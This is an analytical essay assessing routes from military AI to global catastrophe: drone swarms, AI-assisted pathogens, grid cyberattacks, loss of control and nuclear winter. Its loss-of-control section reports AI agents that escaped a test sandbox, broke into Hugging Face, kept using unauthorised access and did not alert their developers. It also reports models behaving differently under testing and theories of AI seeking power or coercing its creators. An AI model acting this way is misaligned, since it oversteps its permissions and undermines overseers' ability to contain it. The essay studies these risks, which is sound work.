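The cautious figures for Ukraine and China are from TechRadar's *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production*. The Russian figure is a Ukrainian intelligence estimate in TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial*. Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* that President Zelensky gave the figure of 10 million in July and wants to reach 20 million. Russia's plan, which Ukraine's commander-in-chief Oleksandr Syrskyi described in *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones*, covers only FPV drones.

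Ukrainian officials often quote capacity or plans rather than output, which partly explains the gap. But Ukraine's cautious figure for 2026 may be too low, because the defence ministry received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). The cautious figure for China is almost certainly too low, because China exported more than 2.4 million drones in the first half of 2026, according to customs data in yam News' *大陸無人機稱霸全球市場 上半年出口逾240萬架、年增25%* (2026).

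The figure of a billion comes from *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI by Andreas Urbanski, a former Google and Airbus employee. He calls it a widely cited estimate but doesn't name its source. It would be about 200 times China's current exports. The world's factories make more than a billion smartphones a year, so the number isn't absurd, but any argument that relies on it needs much better evidence.

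Maas and colleagues' doubt about production therefore no longer applies to a catastrophe of one million deaths. On Aguirre's assumptions, killing that many people would take two million drones, and Ukraine makes more than that in a year even on the lowest estimate. Maas and colleagues had themselves noted that a motivated state might greatly increase its output. Their doubt still applies to killing a tenth of humanity, which would take 1.6 billion drones on the same assumptions. Even if Ukraine and Russia reached their highest figures and China armed every drone it now exports, the three countries would need more than 70 years to make that many.

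A faster build-up would probably need China's help. Urbanski writes that China makes 90 to 98 per cent of the permanent magnets used in drone motors, and RUSI (2025) found that Chinese flight controllers, motors and sensors are ubiquitous. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* explains that aircraft-grade carbon fibre is another bottleneck, because only a few firms can make it and they can't expand quickly. China could therefore slow down most other countries that tried to build a fleet of billions of drones, and would itself be hard to slow down.

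### Whether half would succeed

Ukraine's results offer a rough check on Aguirre's success rate of one half. In April 2026 its drones flew nearly 357,000 missions and hit more than 160,700 targets, a rate of about 45 per cent. However, a target can be a truck or a depot rather than a person. The Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov said drones had hit more than 800,000 targets in 2026 and contributed to killing or badly wounding about 167,000 Russian soldiers, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones*. That is one casualty for about every five targets hit or, at April's hit rate, about every 11 missions.

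At that rate, a million casualties would take about 11 million missions. Soldiers at the front hide, wear armour and shoot back, so civilians caught in the open would be easier to kill. But some of the recorded casualties survived, human pilots flew most of the missions, and the figures come from one side in a war. Assuming one success in ten, rather than one in two, is more cautious and makes every cost five times higher.

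### Reaching people

A drone also has to reach its victims. FPV drones usually fly 10 to 20 kilometres, which is enough at a front line but not for an attack on another continent. Drones that can reach distant cities are much scarcer. In January 2026 Syrskyi said Russia was making 404 Shahed-type long-range drones a day, as reported in *Russia plans to increase production to use up to 1000 drones*. That is about 147,000 a year.

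Russia fired more than 50,000 Shahed drones at Ukraine in 2025. The United Nations counted about 2,500 civilians killed there that year by weapons of all kinds, so at most one civilian died for every 20 Shaheds. At that rate, killing a million people would take 20 million Shaheds, and Russia would need more than 130 years to make that many at its January pace. Russia aimed many of its 2025 drones at power stations and factories, and Ukraine shot down a large share, so a surprise attack on crowds would kill more people per drone.

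An attacker could instead hide small drones near their targets. Ukraine did this with more than 100 drones for its Spider's Web attack, but the preparations took months. Two million drones would need nearly 20,000 operations of that size, and each one would make secrecy much harder to keep. Larger aircraft could carry small drones most of the way and release them near a city, but air defences can detect large aircraft.

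The number of people needed to operate drones is falling. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) reports a Chinese state company's claim that one person can control a swarm of 96 drones. Even at that ratio, two million drones would need about 21,000 operators. Only fully autonomous drones would come close to Aguirre's scenario of one person killing on a huge scale, and people would still have to transport, charge and launch them.

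### Defence

According to *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026), Ukraine reported shooting down 3,500 drones in May 2026. Ukraine defends against drones with guns, jamming and other drones. Autonomy weakens jamming in particular, because drones like those at Zaporizhzhia have no radio link to cut. Each army's jamming therefore gives the other a reason to fly drones without remote pilots, even if neither wants machines to choose their own targets.

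Alexey Turchin, who studies risks to human survival, argues in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* that protection against drones costs more than attack and arrives later, and that people can't live in their basements for more than a few days. But he also says a small drone can fly for only about ten minutes. That isn't long enough to search a city for people who have gone indoors. The drone could land and wait, but people would then have time to find and destroy it. A swarm would probably kill most efficiently in its first hour, and an attacker who wanted to kill hundreds of millions of people would have to keep going long after that.

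### Motive

Governments that can already destroy cities have little need for another way to do it. Maas and colleagues quote the drone specialist Zachary Kallenborn, who thinks a drone swarm could match the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not most modern nuclear weapons. They conclude that armed forces might see swarms as an addition to their nuclear weapons but not a replacement.

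Drones could make mass killing more tempting because software could select victims by face, uniform or ethnic group and leave the buildings standing. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed mostly with machetes and guns murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days, but the organisers needed huge numbers of people to take part. Autonomous weapons could let a government kill on that scale without finding so many willing killers. Maas and colleagues list genocide among the cases that need more research. But even a million deaths in one country would fall outside their definition of a global catastrophe, which requires deaths in several regions of the world. Genocide, the most plausible motive for mass killing with drones, may therefore not lead to a global catastrophe.

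### Turchin's conditions

Turchin wrote in 2018 that drone swarms could threaten humanity's survival only under certain conditions. Each drone would have to cost less than $10, perhaps less than $1, and be able to travel more than 1,000 kilometres, possibly carried by a larger drone. Defences would have to lag behind. Either the major powers would have to treat swarms as a strategic weapon against civilians, or an intense conflict, a hacker or a mistaken command would have to turn a large drone army on civilians. Superintelligence would have to arrive several years after good drone software, because otherwise it would be the greater danger.

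Drones in 2026 are far from meeting the conditions on price and range. Turchin also thought that tens of billions of small military drones might be possible in the 2020s, but known production is about a thousand times smaller. He put the chance of extinction by drone swarm at about 1 per cent without showing how he reached that number, so it is a guess. He thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to collapse in a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons. They might make such a catastrophe worse, without being its main cause, by hunting down people who had survived the bombs or stopping crews from repairing power lines.

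### Pathogens

A contagious disease doesn't have the drone's problems with production and delivery, because infected people spread it, so the number of deaths doesn't depend on how much of it an attacker makes. If AI helped someone create and release a disease much deadlier than Covid-19, it could kill far more than a million people. This risk is the main reason AI companies test their models for knowledge of biology.

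The best experiment so far is Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. The AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. About 5 per cent of the AI group finished all of them, compared with about 7 per cent of the other group.

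Those percentages represent only four and five people. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, even a doubling. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots didn't turn ordinary people into capable laboratory workers over a few weeks, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and models have improved a great deal since then.

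AI companies use their own tests to judge how dangerous newer models are. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon and a higher one for novel kinds. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Reaching a threshold leads to stronger safeguards, but it doesn't prove that anyone could make a weapon with the model's help, so it doesn't contradict the trial.

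None of this is strong evidence about states, the actors that matter for a claim about military AI. Novices struggle mainly because they lack practical skill. A government that wanted biological weapons would hire experienced scientists who have that skill, and give them laboratories, money and years to work. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. AI might help a state's experts in other ways, for example by speeding up research, but a trial with novices can't measure that, because a chatbot could help specialists much more than beginners, or much less.

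States have good reason to avoid contagious weapons, because a disease could spread back to their own people. Turchin expects superpowers to rely less on biological weapons because they are hard to control. AI could weaken this restraint if a government believed, rightly or wrongly, that it could protect its own population with a vaccine. But better vaccines and faster detection of outbreaks would also protect the intended victims.

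An accidental release of a pathogen may be more likely than a deliberate one. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the outbreak stayed local. If governments feared that their rivals were using AI to develop biological weapons, they might start secret programmes of their own, and each laboratory would add some risk of a worse accident. There is no public evidence that the AI race has led to such programmes.

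### Power, water and money

A cyberattack kills many people only if it cuts off something they need for long enough. Past attacks and outages give some idea of how long such failures last:

| Event | Cause | What failed | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, 2015 | Cyberattack | Power for about 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, 2021 | Cyberattack | A major fuel pipeline to the East Coast | About 6 days |
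| CrowdStrike, worldwide, 2024 | Faulty software update | About 8.5 million computers | Hours to about 10 days |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Electrical fault | Power for most of both countries | Less than a day |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Hurricane | Power for nearly the whole island | Months |

People could usually work around the software failures. In Ukraine, engineers went to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand. The hurricane did far more lasting harm because it destroyed the power lines.

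A study for Puerto Rico's government estimated that the hurricane and its aftermath caused about 2,975 deaths in six months, in a population of about 3.3 million. If a cyberattack killed the same share of people, it would have to affect about 1.1 billion to kill a million. This comparison may understate the deaths from a cyberattack, because Puerto Rico received fuel, food and repair crews from outside, and a continent hit by such an attack might get none. But the storm also killed people directly, which a cyberattack would not do.

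A long blackout would also disable much of the water and financial systems, so the attacker wouldn't have to target them separately. Water pumps, treatment works and card payments need electricity, and hospitals usually store only enough generator fuel for a few days. A failure of the banks alone would probably kill far fewer people. When a strike closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970, people kept trading by writing each other cheques. That would be harder in a modern economy, but a government could still ration and deliver food without working banks.

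To keep the power off for months, attackers would probably have to destroy equipment. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory showed in 2007 that this is possible in principle when they wrecked a large diesel generator using only remote commands. The largest transformers can take more than a year to replace, so losing many at once would be very serious. No publicly known cyberattack has come close to causing such a loss.

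AI could remove one of the main obstacles, the amount of skilled work involved. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 had spent at least six months inside the companies' networks, and they would have had to study other grids separately. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and the aim was spying. But a state that can automate most of the work can attack many more power companies at once than its staff could alone.

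Attackers may already have some of the access they need. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese hackers had been inside some US infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so that they could disrupt infrastructure in a crisis. Defenders can use the same AI tools to find and fix weaknesses first, and they know their own systems better. But many power and water companies run old equipment that they can't easily update or switch off. It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

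Russia's conduct in Ukraine is evidence against cyberattack as the main weapon. Russia has skilled hackers and strong reasons to black out Ukrainian cities, yet its missiles and drones have done far more damage to the grid than its hacking has. A large cyberattack would therefore be most dangerous during a war, when bombing could also destroy equipment and keep repair crews away. Maas and colleagues also worry about drone attacks on places where a local failure would have wide effects, such as narrow shipping canals, internet connection points and major farming regions. They note that such attacks don't need autonomous weapons, and they are unsure whether the deaths could reach a million.

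A government that blacked out a nuclear-armed rival for weeks would also risk nuclear retaliation. Under the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy, the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a major non-nuclear attack on its people or infrastructure. If a cyberattack led to millions of deaths within days, the war it provoked would probably have caused most of them.

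## Military AI that acts against its operators

In the routes to disaster described so far, people stay in charge of the machines, whether the machines do their job well or badly. Some writers fear that a military AI could instead pursue an aim nobody gave it and resist when its operators try to stop it, which they call loss of control.

### Which versions of the claim need it

Much of the argument about military AI does not depend on loss of control. Warning software can cause a nuclear war without having any aims, and a government that sends drones to kill civilians is using them as it intends. *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) adds the case of two enemies that each build an AI to kill everyone on the other side. Together, the two AIs would target all of humanity, even though each was doing what its operators ordered.

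The versions of the argument in which AI itself takes over or wipes people out depend on loss of control. They have to show that the AI has harmful aims, that it can reach weapons or influence the people who control them, and that every attempt to stop it fails.

The phrase also covers much smaller failures. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* distinguishes between a wrong recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed attempt to intervene and a system that nobody can bring back under control. In its example, an officer suspends a logistics program's authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but a second program working for the first keeps issuing changes. This is a loss of control, but the officer can contain it if they can still phone the depot.

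In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) imagines that by 2030 the United States and China both have AI that exceeds human ability. The American AI persuades leaders that only it can protect the country, and they give it control of all their defences. Within 12 hours the Chinese AI attacks, the two AIs destroy each other, and almost all advanced technology stops working. Frightened leaders might well give an AI this control, but the story doesn't explain how a war between two AIs would disable almost all advanced technology.

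### Why racing could make it more likely

Rendall and colleagues start from the difficulty of giving an AI the aims its designers want. Developers train AI partly by rewarding good behaviour, but they can't tell from the behaviour why a system produces it. Many different aims could produce the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour later. The aims needn't be hostile to cause harm. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity to ants whose nest lies in the path of a hydroelectric project.

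If unsafe AI is quicker to build than safe AI, a race leaves less time for safety research and draws money and staff away from it. A race also makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate, and its secrecy keeps outsiders from debating the risks. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. A race widens this gap if ability grows faster than control, but a wider gap may still be safe if the controls started with plenty of margin.

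The risk also grows with the number of competitors, because even careful teams will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may go first. Suppose each project has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that its AI is safe, independently of the others. With five projects, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 10 per cent. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on human-level AI, and with that many the chance is about 77 per cent. Most of the 72 probably had no realistic prospect of building such an AI, so the 10 per cent figure is the better illustration.

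Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He wanted the United States to race because a large lead would let it slow down at the critical moment to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed that China wouldn't attack first and that Washington would use its lead this way. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. Their reply is a judgement about one government, and it doesn't refute the idea that a large lead makes caution easier.

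Countries also have a selfish reason to help their rivals with AI safety, because no country gains if another loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think governments could share AI safety methods in the same way.

Their argument makes it plausible that racing raises the risk, but does not show by how much. It also concerns a race that private companies lead, and much of the danger would remain if armed forces took no part. The added risk from military AI should therefore include only what comes from the extra haste and access to weapons that armed forces bring.

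### Military power as a goal

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI able to improve itself would seek military power in pursuit of almost any goal. They build on a 2008 argument by Stephen Omohundro that some intermediate aims are useful for nearly any final goal. Whether an AI is trying to cure diseases or make paperclips, it would do better with more resources and worse if somebody switched it off. If its goal had no limit in space or time, it would eventually conflict with what people or other machines want. It would then need some way to defeat or coerce them, which could include hacking or blackmail as well as missiles.

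The AI's possible enemies include its creators, governments, rival developers and other AIs. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams each succeeded at a random time within a year, the second AI would appear about eight hours after the first, though they acknowledge that most teams are working on something narrower. With five teams, the average gap would be about two months. A short gap is more dangerous because an AI that has rivals close behind and is not yet far cleverer than people might choose a crude method, such as provoking a nuclear war, while a much more capable AI might win without killing anybody.

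They also think an AI that works with its owners would beat one that rebels early. An early rebel has to hide from its creators while it rebuilds itself, and each task makes the other harder. An AI whose owners want to dominate others receives computers, protection and perhaps weapons from them, and can turn on them later. Such owners would most likely be military. If this is right, a government would give the AI these resources itself, and there might be no early rebellion to warn the government of the danger.

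The argument is much weaker for limited goals. World domination would not help a program whose only goal is to keep one airbase supplied until March. Developers could try to give military AI only limited goals like this, though they can't yet be sure which goal a system has learned.

Turchin and Denkenberger quote research by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares predicting that rational agents will trade and cooperate as long as they gain more that way than by force. An AI that needed people to repair its computers would often do better by bargaining with them.

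An AI might not want to improve itself, either. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that it would have the same reasons to fear a more capable successor as people have. Turchin and Denkenberger had noticed this problem but expected the AI to look for a way to control its successors. Competition might also push it to take the risk, just as it pushes people. And even if Salib is right, the AI could still become more capable if people keep improving it themselves.

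### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents escaped the closed environment of an OpenAI cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports the company's admission. Outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while trying to do well on the test.

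In many of those messages, the agents acknowledged that hacking a real company was not part of the assignment, and most of the agents went ahead anyway. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that only a handful of roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. One agent chose not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's systems, citing "huge ethical risks", but kept using its unauthorised access.

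Earlier, in May and June, OpenAI's agents tried to break into government and university websites, including an Australian health portal, without being told to hack (Conger and Kim, *OpenAI’s AI tried breaching 4 other targets, without prompting*). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes two further cases that OpenAI rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose for months. *OpenAI’s risky AI agents crossed another line* (Digital Trends) reports that many incidents began with an ordinary request to find information, and that most of those reviewed so far had little or no effect.

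Other developers' models have done similar things. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had given them internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers. According to Eurasia Review, Anthropic disclosed in October that its Claude models had also taken unintended actions, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website, with minimal effect.

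These events differ from a weapon system turning on its owner in each of the three respects that matter:

| | The 2026 incidents | A weapon system turning on its owner |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To pass a test or finish a task | Something that requires defeating the operators |
| Access | Websites and company computers | Weapons, or people willing to fire them |
| Stopping it | Staff contained the tests, but found some other cases late | Operators try to stop it and fail |

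The incidents show that an AI agent can go beyond its task even when it can tell where the task ends. They are much weaker evidence that an agent would seek power for its own sake.

They point more directly to a military danger that can arise without an AI rebelling. An agent ordered to disable one enemy radar might keep trying until it spreads into a network that also carries nuclear warnings. The enemy could mistake this for preparation for a first strike. The delay in discovering some of the OpenAI cases is especially worrying here, because a nuclear crisis could be over before anyone knew the agent had gone too far.

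### Separated networks

Armed forces keep their most important networks separate from the internet, so an AI that escaped from a company's computers couldn't simply take over their weapons. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which a chatbot goes online and launches missiles. That objection would hold even if AI agents overran the internet, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September could become possible within 6 to 12 months.

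But separation gives less protection against software that the armed forces install themselves. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run their AI on its classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). In May and June, OpenAI's agents were trying to break into government websites. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the contractual limits on its use of these tools.

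A classified network is still not a launch system, so a model running on one can't fire a missile.

Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon had also sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". There are good reasons to want this, since a model that refuses to discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb disposal team. But a refusal can also stop a harmful order from being carried out, and without refusals, safety depends more on other safeguards.

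The US Army is looking for AI agents that can attack enemy computer systems, including ones cut off from the internet. Biddle's *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026) made the plans public. The agents would copy themselves to other machines, report back as little as possible and work with "minimal human oversight", according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). It isn't known whether the project has produced a working tool.

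Such an agent could be hard to recall even if it had no aims beyond its orders. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* summarises a 2025 argument by Dubber and Lazar that cyber agents of this kind are the most urgent military AI threat and don't need superintelligence to be dangerous. Software can copy itself and run on many machines at once, so destroying one copy may achieve little. The agent's owners could be unable to stop it because of how they designed it.

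### People and supplies

Military force depends on fuel, spare parts and people. Crews operate missile submarines, and people charge and load most drones. An AI that turned a drone fleet on its owners might do terrible damage on the first day but have little left to fight with by the end of the week.

Zweibelson dismisses as mere hope the idea that people could cut off such an AI's power and resources, and reports the view that the AI would quickly master robotics. But designing a robot is much faster than building the mines, factories and power stations needed to replace human workers.

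A better reply is that the AI could get people to work for it. Rendall and colleagues cite 2026 research in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. They also quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI might send copies of itself to governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. The Chinese ship incident showed that officers already act on intelligence written by AI, so an AI might be able to start a war without controlling any weapons.

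However, an AI that relies on people has a reason to keep the power stations and farms running. Turchin and Denkenberger think it would make sense for an AI to cause a global catastrophe only if it had its own energy source and a safe location. Until then, a successful takeover would be a disaster, but it might leave civilisation working under the AI's control rather than cause it to collapse.

### Whether the aims would be harmful

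Nobody has established that advanced AI will have harmful aims. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a capable AI need not seek power or resist people who intervene. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who concluded in her 2023 review of the evidence that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. They also cite a survey of AI experts in which 40 per cent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though this included AI too weak to threaten anyone.

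Testing can't easily show whether a military AI would act against its operators, because advanced models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they appear, but they aren't evidence of harmful aims.

Military use might make such aims more likely. Turchin and Denkenberger expect a military AI to be better at violence than at negotiation, and so to prefer solving problems with violence. But armed forces want weapons that obey, and would have strong reason to reject one that ignored an order to stop.

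Defence programmes can test whether an AI obeys its operators without first working out its goals. Eurasia Review proposes that they show, under stress, that operators can withdraw the AI's authority from every process acting on its behalf, and that independent records confirm the withdrawal. Operators would also have to show that they can keep essential work going without the AI. Otherwise, a commander might not dare to switch it off during a war, even if the off switch works.

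## From a large war to civilisational collapse

If one of these routes leads to a large nuclear war, whether civilisation collapses will depend on how many people the explosions kill, which ports, power stations and factories survive, and whether smoke from burning cities ruins harvests in countries that took no part. A war that wrecked only the countries fighting it would be a global catastrophe but not a collapse, because institutions and supply chains would still work in most of the world.

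### Deaths in the countries at war

In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues published a widely cited estimate of deaths from nuclear war. In their largest scenario, 4,400 warheads explode over cities in the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and kill 360 million people directly. That is more than four times the death toll of the Second World War, but only about 5 per cent of the world's population. The countries hit might well cease to function. For collapse to reach most of the world, the war would also have to harm billions of people far from any explosion.

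The choice of targets matters a great deal even inside those countries. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examined a Soviet attack on American nuclear forces that spared the economy. It concluded that the country could restore production and remain self-sufficient, and that the main task would be to end the disorder. That conclusion may now be too optimistic, because the American economy depends far more on computers and imports than it did then.

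This matters for the false-alarm route, because a leader who launches missiles before an apparent attack can destroy them might aim mainly at the enemy's forces. But many military targets are near cities, and the enemy could aim its reply at cities.

### Infrastructure and trade

The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an evidence review requested by Congress in 2021, describes how damage could spread through the connections between countries. A wrecked port, for example, can put people out of work on another continent. The war in Ukraine disrupted almost a third of the world's wheat market and worsened a rise in food prices. A war between the United States and Russia would remove two of the largest grain exporters, along with much of the fuel and fertiliser that farmers elsewhere buy. Roughly half of the world's people eat food grown with synthetic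 nitrogen fertiliser.

*Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, a US government study, raised this worry in the 1970s. It warned that distant countries could suffer heavily if the grain exporters' farms and transport failed, because so many people already relied on imported food.

Xia and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much trade matters. They calculated how many people each country could feed from its own harvest if all international food trade stopped but nothing else changed. Even without soot in the sky, about 5 per cent of the world's people, or some 350 million, would go without food.

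The same connections could also let countries outside the war help by rerouting ships, sharing fuel and taking in refugees, as they have after smaller disasters. The National Academies could not estimate which effect would be stronger, because most economic models describe gradual change and assume that supply and demand stay roughly in balance. No model of trade has been tested on the loss of several of the largest economies within a week.

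### The nuclear winter calculation

Nuclear winter is global cooling caused by soot from cities that nuclear weapons have set on fire. To estimate how many people it would kill, researchers start with the number of warheads, their explosive power and their targets. In Xia and colleagues' smallest scenario, 100 warheads, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, explode over Indian and Pakistani cities.

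Each explosion starts fires over a wide area. If there is plenty to burn and the wind is light, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from all sides and drives a column of smoke upwards. The height of the smoke is crucial because rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the stratosphere lies above the rain. Sunlight heats the soot there and lifts it further, so it can stay up for years. Xia and colleagues took the amount of soot from earlier work instead of simulating the fires, and used values from 5 million tonnes in the smallest war to 150 million in the largest.

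A climate model then calculates how much sunlight the soot blocks. Average temperatures over farmland fall by up to 1.5°C with 5 million tonnes of soot and by up to 14.8°C with 150 million. The cooling is worst in the first two years but lasts more than ten.

A crop model estimates the harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat in this weather. With 5 million tonnes of soot, these crops yield 7 per cent fewer calories over the first five years. With 47 million tonnes the loss reaches about half, and with 150 million about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years.

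Estimating deaths from harvests requires assumptions about how people behave. Xia and colleagues assume that people eat all stored food in the first year and that countries stop trading food. In the version below, people eat half the grain that would have gone to livestock. Each country gives as many people as it can 1,911 calories a day, which is just enough to survive on, and everyone else gets nothing and dies by the end of the second year.

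| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 | 5,341 |

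The world population in these calculations is 6.7 billion, so the largest war starves about 80 per cent of humanity. The last two columns can't simply be added, because the famine figures don't subtract people the explosions have already killed.

Newspapers often repeat the finding that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people. That figure comes from the scenarios with 250 or 500 warheads of 100 kilotons. India and Pakistan had about 360 warheads between them in January 2026, and most are probably much smaller than 100 kilotons. The largest scenario also assumes too many available warheads, because its 4,400 is more than all nine nuclear states have deployed. They have enough in storage to make up the difference but would need time to bring those warheads into use.

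The smallest scenario is weaker evidence about the effects of soot than it seems. Ending trade leaves about 350 million people without food even with a normal harvest, more than the 255 million in the table. The table's figure is lower because people eat some of the grain that would otherwise feed animals. Whether a small nuclear war starves hundreds of millions therefore depends mostly on whether exporters keep selling food.

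### The dispute over soot

The estimates above come from scientists at universities and civilian research centres, including Alan Robock of Rutgers University. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, reached a very different result for the same 100-warhead war. It simulated the fireball, the spreading fire and the smoke in detail. In the simulation, most of the soot stayed below the weather systems, where rain would remove it. Temperatures changed little and only briefly, mainly around the Arctic, and there was no nuclear winter.

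According to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), the Los Alamos group and Robock's group disagree about how much soot a burning city produces and what kind of fire would follow the explosion. In the Los Alamos results, about 0.2 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, about 6 per cent of what the fires produced. Robock's group had assumed 5 million tonnes, 25 times as much.

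Robock and colleagues replied that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel, too much wind and too short a running time. They also objected that it left out the heat released when water vapour in the smoke condenses into cloud, which lifts the smoke higher. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team reported new simulations with a range of fuel loads. The team also pointed out that the surface wind in its original simulation, 2.4 metres a second, was light enough for a firestorm, but accepted that the effect of condensation needed more work.

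Later research suggests that this omission was serious. In 2022 Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps compared dry and moist smoke columns and found that firestorm smoke can't reach the stratosphere without the heat from condensation. A relative humidity of about 50 per cent was enough, and most of the world is usually at least that humid. They concluded that simulations that leave out this heat shouldn't be used to study how high firestorm smoke rises. Their result is strong evidence against treating the Los Alamos finding as a general rule, but only for fires that become firestorms.

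Not every burning city produces a firestorm. Hiroshima had one, but Nagasaki didn't because of its terrain and where the bomb fell. A comment on the forum post *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* sensibly suggests that researchers estimate how many explosions would start firestorms instead of averaging the two groups' results. The commenter guesses that about 100 firestorms might cause a serious nuclear winter.

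There is little direct evidence to settle the matter. Recent forest fires in Canada and Australia put smoke into the stratosphere, where the sun heated it and lifted it higher, as the models predict. But they produced at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the smallest war in the table would. The firestorms of the Second World War were too few to have a clear effect on the climate. They also burned wooden cities, which contained less concrete and plastic than modern ones.

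Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that the two sides of the nuclear winter debate have mostly divided by employer since the 1980s. He argues that scientists at weapons laboratories have an interest in doubting nuclear winter, because it implies that even a successful first strike would starve the attacker, and he complains that they don't work with university researchers. This is a good reason to want independent checks, but it isn't evidence about how high smoke rises, and many of the university scientists want disarmament, which could bias them too. Results also differ between the weapons laboratories. Lawrence Livermore's *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* modelled the same war as Los Alamos, and its simulated firestorms lifted much more soot.

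### What researchers have added since 2022

The National Academies did not take a side. They judged that scientists understand the climate fairly well, but know much less about how cities burn, how ecosystems respond and how people would react. Uncertainty accumulates at each step, so the final death toll is the least certain estimate. The review did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout.

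The review's most useful correction is to assume a smaller war. The largest of its four scenarios involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia and colleagues' largest, and the others involve 400, 150 and one. The review assumes that states would use about half of their arsenals and keep the rest to deter other enemies. It also recommends a realistic mix of targets, since many warheads would fall on silos and bases with little to burn.

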